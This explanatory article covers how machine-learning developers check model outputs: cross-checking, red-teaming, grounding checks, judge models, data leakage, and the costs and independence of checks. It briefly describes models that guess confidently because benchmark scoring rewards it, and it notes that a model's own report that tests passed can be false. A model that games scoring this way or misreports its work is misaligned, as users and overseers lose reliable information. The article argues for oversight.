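# How machine learning developers check their own systems: cross-checking outputs, red-teaming and verifying information

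## The three practices and the terms they use

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote, so its developers can't tell from its code how it will behave and have to test it. The usual advice is not to act on a model's result until something other than the model has checked it, and three practices follow from this.

*Cross-checking* means comparing a model's output with a second answer or judgement on the same question, from a person, an ordinary program or another model. *Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which the system fails, while acting as an adversary or a careless user. *Verifying information* means tracing a claim or dataset to its source and checking that the source exists and supports it.

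*Developer* means anyone who trains a model or builds a product on one. An *output* is anything the model produces, whether a prediction, a text, a program, or an action such as sending an email.

### One support model, from training to use

The company T-Tech runs a model that answers customers' questions about its referral programme, which pays bonuses when one customer invites another. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) covers the model from its training data to its use in live service.

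The team started with an existing language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and past conversations between customers and human operators. The obvious plan was to train the model to imitate the operators, but the team first checked the operators' replies. Walker, a separate checking program built on a language model, split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the company documents and customer records that the support model could consult. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims.

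This doesn't mean that the operators were wrong a quarter of the time. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the model's side, and an operator may well have seen the full record. But a model that learns to copy such replies learns to state things it has no means of looking up. So verifying information came in before training began. Editors used Walker's list of gaps to extend the company documents, and training then gave the model credit only for what the evidence supported. Leaving aside a bonus for looking things up and penalties for breaking rules or running on too long, the score for an answer was

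p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p measures how far the evidence the model had retrieved supports the claims in its answer, and c is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer covers, adjusted for whether it met the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's points earns 0.3. One that covers all of them earns 1, and if only half of its claims have support, the score drops to 0.5.

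The team cross-checked the model's outputs during testing. They took 500 real conversations that the company's older bot had failed to handle, kept them out of training, and had a *judge model* (a language model that grades another model's output) compare each answer with the evidence behind it. The judge flagged 68.6% of the written answers from the original Qwen model and 8.6% of those from the trained one. Four judges ranked the main candidates in the same order, but the percentages varied with the judge and its instructions, so it's safer to read 8.6% as a comparison than as the model's true error rate.

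Red-teaming also belongs at the testing stage, but it needs different questions. Those 500 conversations were a random sample, whereas a red-teamer picks the cases most likely to go wrong, such as a customer who asks about someone else's bonus, one who insists that an operator already promised the money, or one who asks about an offer that the documents never mention. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner says that red-teamers look for cases where the system "is simply not capable of giving a reasonable answer". Real incidents can supply such cases too. *RAGAL* (2026) describes how the builders of a government agency's technical support assistant replayed two real incidents through it and found three defects that none of their synthetic tests had caught. In one of them, a ranking rule put eight passages from manuals above the one past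 support ticket that mattered, although the underlying search had ranked that ticket first or second.

T-Tech would also release a model only if human reviewers found critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments they examined. A condition like this, or a required approval from a named person, is called a *release gate*. In a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the chosen model's conversations and in 3.1% of those from a version trained to imitate a stronger model. Both passed, and the team moved the better one to a larger test. There, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% under the old bot to 80.8%. Reviewers examined 722 segments from this test and found a critical-error rate of 0.7%.

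Checking continues after release because the facts change. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how product launches and new help articles keep changing the correct answers. The LinkedIn team keeps dated snapshots of its documents and can return to an earlier version of the system's instructions if quality falls. When bad material got into the search index, engineers redirected questions to a pool of documents they knew to be safe, which cut recovery time from hours to minutes.

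### Ground truth, verifiers and their two mistakes

All of this depends on having something to compare an output with. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, established by a source other than the model under test. In customer support it is often approved guidance. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a test set of 132 real support cases, each with guidance that experienced specialists had approved during routine quality control. They approved it before the model existed, so the model's answers couldn't have influenced their judgement. The model never saw the guidance while answering, so it couldn't copy it.

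Sometimes a model should say that it can't answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that was asked how much a firm called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents it retrieved covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The model replied that the firm had raised nothing, but the ground truth was "Unable to answer". Checking only for contradictions between the answer and the documents would have missed this error.

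A *verifier* is any component, person or procedure that accepts or rejects an output before someone uses it. Walker was a verifier for training data. Other examples are an operator who reads a draft before sending it and an independent verification layer, which is a separate component that every output must pass. A verifier can err by letting a wrong output through (a *false acceptance*) or by blocking a right one (a *false rejection*).

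Suppose a support model writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones lets through 20 wrong answers and holds back 45 of the 900 right ones. Customers then see 875 answers, of which about 2.3% are wrong, instead of 10% without the verifier. Making the verifier stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A verifier that blocks everything never accepts a wrong answer, but it is useless. A model can also avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, which is why Stoianov and colleagues reported both their model's rate of unsupported answers and how often it answered at all (88.9% of the time, against 60.2% for the imitation-trained version).

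For this reason, a single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error a verifier makes. Wang and colleagues compared their judge model with human labels on 100 support chats and found 87% agreement. The remaining 13% could all be false rejections, which would be a nuisance, or all false acceptances, which would let bad answers reach customers. The human labels were also open to dispute, since the three trained reviewers who supplied them agreed with one another 92% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote.

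### Verification and validation

Engineers separate two questions that everyday speech runs together. *Verification* asks whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* asks whether that was the right specification to begin with. ("Verifying information" uses the verb in its ordinary sense of checking that something is true.)

T-Tech's support model shows how a system can do well on the first question and badly on the second. The team trained one version with an extra reward for matching templates, drawn from operators' answers, that set out what to tell the customer and how to say it. A judge model calibrated against human preferences favoured this version in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version, and saved much less of the operators' time. It was the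 better model by the standard of the templates, but they were a poor measure of what the company wanted.

Even the share of conversations closed only approximates how many customers were helped, because a customer may give up. Stoianov and colleagues therefore also measured the share of people who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. They could do less about errors in the company's records. A grounding check confirms that an answer matches those records, so if they give last year's bonus, the answer will pass the check and mislead the customer. The team acknowledges that nothing guarantees the sources are correct or complete.

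### Model developers and downstream developers

A developer's options after a failed check depend on how much of the system they control. A *model developer* can change the model itself by retraining it with different data or a different reward. A *downstream developer* builds on a model that someone else trained, and usually can only test it and add other components around it, such as instructions, document search, filters and human review. T-Tech did not create Qwen, but it could retrain it and so had a model developer's options. LinkedIn built its support system on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model accessed through Microsoft's cloud, and chose not to retrain it, reasoning that support knowledge changes too fast.

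LinkedIn's position is common. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems in which a model carries out tasks in several steps, and interviewed 20 teams, for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that 70% rely on instructing an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models from commercial suppliers. Such teams depend on their supplier's decisions, and in some cases a newer model broke a working product, so the team had to keep the old model running beside it.

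Human evaluation is the main checking method for 74% of the teams, and 75% don't use a formal *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events during 2025, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry.

### Where the practices came from

None of the three practices began with machine learning. Red-teaming takes its name from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack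 classified computer systems and report the weaknesses. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also trace the practice to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates and to the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles.

In the 1970s, engineers of safety-critical software began experimenting with an early form of cross-checking. Separate teams wrote the same program from one specification, and the engineers ran the versions side by side and compared their results. Verifying information is an older practice. Historians have long tested documents for forgery and preferred first-hand records to later retellings, and American magazines began employing fact-checkers in the 1920s.

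Machine learning developers adopted these practices piecemeal. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues, in a collaboration led by OpenAI, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early and influential case for such practices. According to Singh and colleagues, it argued that outsiders need ways to verify developers' claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and it treated red-teaming as an institutional means of scrutiny. Governments have since issued their own guidance.

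### What downstream developers worry about and what they do

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) examine how far ordinary practice has caught up. They interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made models and surveyed 86 more. They also used the same list of concerns to sort all 874 entries then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

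The surveyed developers worried about nearly everything on the list. 97% rated the content of the data they use to adapt a model as very or extremely important, and 87% gave reliability the same rating. Average scores ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56, so the ranking depends on small differences. The lowest score went to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a product for something it wasn't built to do.

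That ranking seems somewhat off when compared with the incidents, though. Reliability failures appeared in 50.3% of the reports, and irresponsible or unintended use came third at 30.9%, just behind harmful or biased output. Problems with the adaptation data, which worried developers most, appeared in 7.6%. Some of that gap must come from the database itself, because the public can see a car run a red light but not a flaw in a dataset. The incidents also didn't come from the interviewees' own products, so they can't show that any particular team's checks failed.

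The developers' practices are less consistent than their concerns. More than 80% said they regularly work on the quality of their data, and around three quarters regularly build test sets. The depth of this work varies widely. One interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe, while others combined automatic scores with human review of the low-scoring cases. Depending on the type of risk, between 24% and 34% gave documentation a low priority. Collecting users' reports of failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% had never done it. Few interviewees described studying a model's risks before choosing it. Several relied on the supplier's reputation instead, and one said of Meta's models that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

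Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Respondents rated a shortage of staff and poor documentation of the models they build on as their greatest difficulties, and 85% said they lacked suitable tests and benchmarks. Gao and colleagues ask model developers to fill in *model cards*, a standard summary of a model's data, test results and intended uses that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. They also want policymakers and researchers to provide a concrete checklist for each stage of development, because existing rules leave too much to interpretation. For example, one interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" but left its staff to work out what that meant.

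These are self-reports, and the interviewers recruited through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, starting with the largest organisations, so small teams may be worse off than reported. Van der Maden and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product out and trusting their impression, and 15 brought in subject experts. Even when teams had evidence that a product was failing, they could not tell whether the fault lay in their instructions, the document search or the model. A downstream developer can fix only the first two.

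## The argument for not trusting a model's results blindly

The argument for checking has three premises. A model that scores well on tests may do worse in real use. A model's confidence, its explanation of an answer and its report that a task succeeded all come from the same system as the answer, so they can't replace a check. And the harm from a wrong output often outweighs the effort of the check that would have caught it. Together these premises support checking outputs wherever the benefit justifies the effort. They don't imply that models are usually wrong or that people do better. The third premise is false in some cases, and the argument doesn't justify checking in those cases.

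### Test scores that don't carry over

A model's test score may not carry over to real use because of *data leakage*, which means that the model gets information in training or testing that it would not have later. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether patients had high blood pressure, using inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. The model could score well because doctors had already diagnosed the patients who took those drugs. New patients would not yet have a prescription, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would diagnose them.

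Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 fields documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 294 studies, and all 22 papers reported leakage. Sometimes test data had ended up in the training data, for instance when a dataset contained the same record twice and one copy went into each set. In other cases the two sets were separate, but the test set did not represent the people the researchers were making claims about. A study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on other images of patients from the training set. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

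Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every one of those results failed to reproduce because of leakage, and once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better. An earlier version of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), adds that nobody could have caught these errors from the papers alone, without the data and code.

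Kapoor and Narayanan present their count of 294 known cases as a lower bound. It isn't an error rate, because they looked for papers that documented failures. They also studied scientific research, where a small difference between two models can decide a claim. A product team often needs only a rough estimate of a model's performance, and it can get one that leakage doesn't distort by releasing the model to a few real users, as T-Tech did in its nine-day trial. So the premise applies most strongly before a live trial, or where one isn't possible.

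Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the *model info sheet*, a 21-question form in which researchers must argue that their results are free of each type of leakage. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still calls leakage a recurring problem in that field and recommends the same form.

A model can also score worse simply because it is used in a new place. Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records, sells hospitals a model that scans records and warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The *AUC* is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin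 toss would get 0.5, so the same model ranged from slightly worse than chance to useful, depending on the setting.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. That is a clear improvement, but performance still varied a good deal between institutions, and most hospitals would notice the false alarms first. The paper describes a high alert burden and a low *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct.

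A sepsis model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 80% of those patients and 15% of the rest. It then raises 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so only 22% of its alerts are right. The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients before relying on it, and to plan for false positives. Many health systems install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

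### Confidence, explanations and reports of success

Developers would need fewer outside checks if a model reliably signalled when it was unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models often don't. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

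Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. They prove that a model fitted this way will make errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof turns the model into a classifier. Take an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

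err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements in the mix that it misclassifies, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this stage too. So if a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, nearly 20% or more of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

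Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers tune their models to these scores. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. If they deducted three points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would raise a model's average score only if its chance of being right, p, were above 75%, since p − 3(1 − p) is positive only when p exceeds 0.75.

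The examples in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" come from models available in May 2025, so they illustrate how hallucinations arise but shouldn't be read as current error rates. The paper's theorem covers only the first stage of training, and the rest of its case is an argument about incentives.

A model's confidence is still evidence that its answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the model sounds confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Hearing a confident answer should raise a developer's estimate that it is right from 90% to only about 90.5%. If the model sounded confident in just 10% of its wrong answers, the same tone would raise the estimate to almost 99%. A developer can't tell from the tone alone which of these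 models they have, so they have to compare a sample of answers with ground truth.

A model's explanation may not help people judge its answer, even though they can check the steps for mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to 40 competition-style mathematics questions, half of them wrong, and asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test to judge whether the answers were right. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justifications and 80.9% of the time with them.

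That gap is about four judgements out of 152, too few to conclude that justifications do harm. But they added little for the students, who could work out the problems themselves. Justifications helped judge models much more when the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw a justification. When they were allowed to reason, they reached 85.0% without one. An explanation can therefore help a checker who would otherwise not work through the problem.

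Zhu and colleagues compared the justifications that seven models wrote for their answers on five benchmarks, using judge models as readers. The most accurate models' justifications tended to rank among the worst for helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. This drop in usefulness came mainly from the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training on grade-school arithmetic. They looked at wrong answers that had fooled the readers when shown alone. At one stage of training, adding the justification let readers spot 71.7% of these errors. After the next stage, which trained the model towards responses that people prefer, readers spotted 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all the responses more fluent, which removed cues readers could have used.

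They then tried to repair the justifications. Simpler language and numbered steps gave mixed results, and all the purely stylistic changes made results worse on grade-school arithmetic. Hedging the answers in which the model had least confidence worked no better than hedging every answer. Two methods did help, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The gains were modest, at most 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the readers were again judge models. Still, the results fit the premise well, because outside information helped more than restyling what the model had already written.

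A report of success deserves the same treatment. If a coding model writes that all the tests pass, its developer should run the tests.

### When a check is worth its cost

Neither of these premises says how much checking to do. That depends on costs, and the rule is simple enough to write down. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the check catches, and L the average loss from an error that gets through. Let k be the cost of one check, f the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags, and a the cost of each false alarm. Checking every output pays when

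e × c × L > k + (1 − e) × f × a

Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and each error that reaches a customer costs $5,000. A check costs $20 and catches 70% of the errors, but it also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, at $100 each. The table gives the average result per output for this model and for one that makes errors in only 0.2% of its outputs.

| | 2% errors | 0.2% errors |
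|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | $70.00 | $7.00 |
| Cost of the check | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of false alarms | $4.90 | $4.99 |
| Net result | gain of $45.10 | loss of $17.99 |

With these figures the break-even error rate is about 0.7%. Below that rate, checking every output costs more than it saves, so some checks will stop being worthwhile as models improve. But the size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If each error cost $50,000, checking the better model would again gain about $45 per output. A developer can therefore concentrate checks on the outputs where an error would cost the most. T-Tech's support model might answer one customer who asks how the referral programme works and another who asks how much money they are owed. The second answer is more worth checking, even if the model is equally reliable on both.

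The rule depends on accurate numbers, and some of them are hard to estimate. The harm from a false alarm depends on how many there are, because nurses who receive mostly false sepsis alerts may stop reading them, which lowers the share of errors caught. People's tendency to defer to automated systems also lowers that share. The average loss can be low even when there is a small chance of a disaster that no company could absorb.

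Another difficulty is that the developer pays for the check while someone else often bears the loss. If only $500 of each $5,000 loss falls on the developer, checking the weaker model saves the developer $7 per output and costs almost $25. A developer who counts only their own money will skip the check, even though it is worth $45 per output to everyone combined. When the loss falls on patients, or on customers who can't easily complain, this seems a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the developer.

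### When the model is better than its checker

Critics of routine checking can point out that a model may be more accurate than the person checking it. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it works through a case in steps, using a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its working diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

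Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers another study with a similar result, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. The objection is therefore serious, since a doctor who overruled MAI-DxO at every disagreement would usually make the diagnosis worse.

A checker can flag doubtful answers without overruling the model. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a checker flags 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker flags 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 125 flagged answers, 24% are wrong, compared with about 2.3% of the other 875. A flagged answer is therefore roughly ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

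This checker gives the right verdict on 88.5% of the answers. Approving every answer would be right 95% of the time, because that is how often the model is correct. The checker is still useful because it shows the developer which answers to check again. The developer should send flagged answers for a further test, or to someone with more time or expertise, rather than discard them all, since 76% of them are correct.

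A checker's flags are informative only if it flags wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose 5% of all the answers are wrong. If the checker flagged 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, 5% of the flagged answers would also be wrong. This can happen when the checker has the same blind spots as the model or doesn't understand the problem.

The physicians in Microsoft's study illustrate how many needless queries a weak checker can raise. One of them might diagnose each hard case with references and query the system whenever the two diagnoses differed. In 100 cases, the system would be right in 83. If the physician were equally likely to be right whether or not the system was, the physician would agree with about 30 of those and query the other 53. If the two also never made the same mistake, the physician would query all 17 of the system's errors, for a total of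 70 queries to find 17 mistakes. These assumptions favor the physician, because a case the system gets wrong is probably hard for a person too. The diagnosis would be very reliable where the two agreed, but that would cover only 30 cases.

For cases like these, a biopsy or a blood test that separates the two leading diagnoses would be a better check than repeating the whole diagnosis. A pharmacist can also spot a dangerous dose without knowing what the patient has. The study compared physicians working alone with the system working alone, so it didn't measure how well physicians catch the system's mistakes. It also left out specialist teams, and its simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

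Microsoft could report the 83% figure only because each case had an expected diagnosis to check the system's answer against. Anyone who argues that a model is too accurate to need checking is therefore relying on an earlier check of its accuracy.

### Where the checking can stop

If a model needs a checker because it might be wrong, the checker seems to need one too, because it might also be wrong. Taken literally, this means every checker would need another checker, and nobody could act on anything.

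The cost rule offers one way to end the regress, which is to stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than the loss it prevents, even if some errors remain. In the example with 2% errors, the first check catches 14 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs. It passes 937 outputs, of which 6 are wrong, an error rate of about 0.64%. A second check of the same price and quality would cost about $25 per output and prevent about $22 of loss. It would lose money even if it failed independently of the first, which is a generous assumption.

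In other cases, checking can stop at something easier to trust than the model. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice may be ten lines long, so a person can read all of it. The outcome can also show whether the model was right. A hospital will eventually learn, for most of its patients, whether they had sepsis, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the model that predicted it. These checks can fail too, because programs have bugs, benchmark tests can be faulty and doctors sometimes record the wrong diagnosis. They only have to be more reliable than the thing they check, and likely to fail for different reasons.

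A developer can also test the checker on a sample instead of checking it on every output. The developer can plant 100 known errors among ordinary outputs and count how many the checker catches, then add some known correct outputs and count the false alarms. This test measures c and f from the cost rule, and it needs repeating only when the checker or the kind of error changes.

### Trust that rests on a record

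Trusting a model blindly means acting on its results without knowing how often they are wrong in the setting where it is used. A developer who has compared enough of its outputs with ground truth has better grounds for trust and may reasonably leave most outputs unchecked, as the cost rule recommends for the model with 0.2% errors. A developer who trusts the model blindly might usually act the same way, but wouldn't know what error rate they were accepting.

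A short run of correct outputs is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through an audit of 50 random outputs without an error (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). With 500 outputs, the chance is below 1 in 20,000. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that started with "vibe checks", which probably covered far fewer than 500 outputs.

A model's track record also applies only to one version in one setting. The results for Epic's first sepsis model could not show that the second was reliable, and good results in one hospital didn't guarantee good results in the next. A downstream developer whose supplier replaces the underlying model has to rebuild much of the track record.

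Keeping the error-rate estimate up to date needn't cost much. In the low-error example, checking every output loses about $18 per output, while checking a random 5% loses about 90 cents, averaged over all outputs. For a product with 10,000 outputs a month, a 5% sample means 500 checks. These would find, on average, fewer than one real error a month if the error rate stayed at 0.2%, and about seven if it rose to 2%.

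## Cross-checking: when a second opinion is independent evidence

A second opinion helps most when it is wrong on different questions from the first. Two models trained on much the same text can confirm each other's mistakes, like two students who learned from the same faulty textbook. Developers therefore need to know how often the checks are wrong on the same questions, as well as how often each one is wrong.

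Two checks, A and B, fail independently when the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. In symbols,

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two checks fail independently, each on 10% of inputs, both should fail on 1%. A *common-mode failure* happens when several versions or checks fail on the same input, often from a shared cause.

Suppose three programs answer the same questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. The vote fails when at least two programs are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

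Now suppose all three programs fail together on 5% of inputs because of a shared cause, such as an error in a document they all read. Each program is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so it fails independently on about 5.3% of the other inputs. The vote now fails on the shared 5%, plus about 0.8% where at least two programs happen to fail at once, for a total of about 5.8%. Adding more programs would shrink only the 0.8%, so a vote among a hundred of them would still be wrong 5% of the time.

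Programs can fail together even without a shared flaw, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 55% of those but only 5% of the easy ones. Each is again wrong 10% of the time overall. Even if the programs fail independently within each group, two of them will both fail on 3.25% of inputs, more than three times the 1% that the formula gives. So keeping two teams apart doesn't guarantee that their programs fail independently.

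### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The engineers who ran several versions of a program side by side called the method *N-version programming*. They expected separate teams to rarely make the same mistake, so a majority vote would be far more reliable than any one version. Some hoped this would let them spend less on testing each version. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals each relied on two separately written programs.

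Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of that expectation in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read radar points, work out which of 15 conditions they met, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

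Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. If P₀ is the probability that no version fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, the probability of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126 cases in a million. They observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Eight versions failed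 together on two of the cases.

The joint failures involved versions from both universities, so taking the same class can't explain them. Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form and checking whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

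Knight and Leveson tested one small program and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

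The critics blamed casual student programming and thin testing, and predicted that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, which compared well with the UCLA experiments for which such data had been published. Their most convincing evidence was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which came close to testing the critics' prediction. Its development process was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part, but its results also showed that the programs did not fail independently.

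The UCLA group also reported that identical faults were rare in its own six-version experiment, with one matching pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not code, and that two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group hadn't published a test of whether the failures coincided.

Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group of versions as failing whenever most of its members were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. The critics objected that a voter would then find no majority and wouldn't pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no result is also a failure. The critics have the stronger argument wherever a safe fallback exists. When the A310's two programs disagree, the system disconnects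 and the crew can still land. In the same situation, the Swedish signals turn red, and a support model can hand the customer to an operator. The danger in systems like these is that two checks give the same wrong answer.

The reply also contains a figure that supports voting. A single version failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a vote among three failed on only 0.004%. Voting therefore removed most of the failures, but it left thirty or forty times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently, which would be a rate of around 0.0001% based on their published failure counts.

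### The same experiment with coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, and the cost kept N-version programming to a few specialised fields. Language models make extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models working as coding agents, which could use tools and correct their own work. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

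The 48 versions ran on a million random cases, and 429 of those cases made at least two versions fail. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 115 such cases. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty versions mishandled two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle centred on the middle of the longest side also contains them. Their programs therefore sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

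Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but a good part of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad version. That version failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 versions averaged about 173 each. Voting works well against an outlier like that because the other versions in its group rarely make the same mistake. It can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

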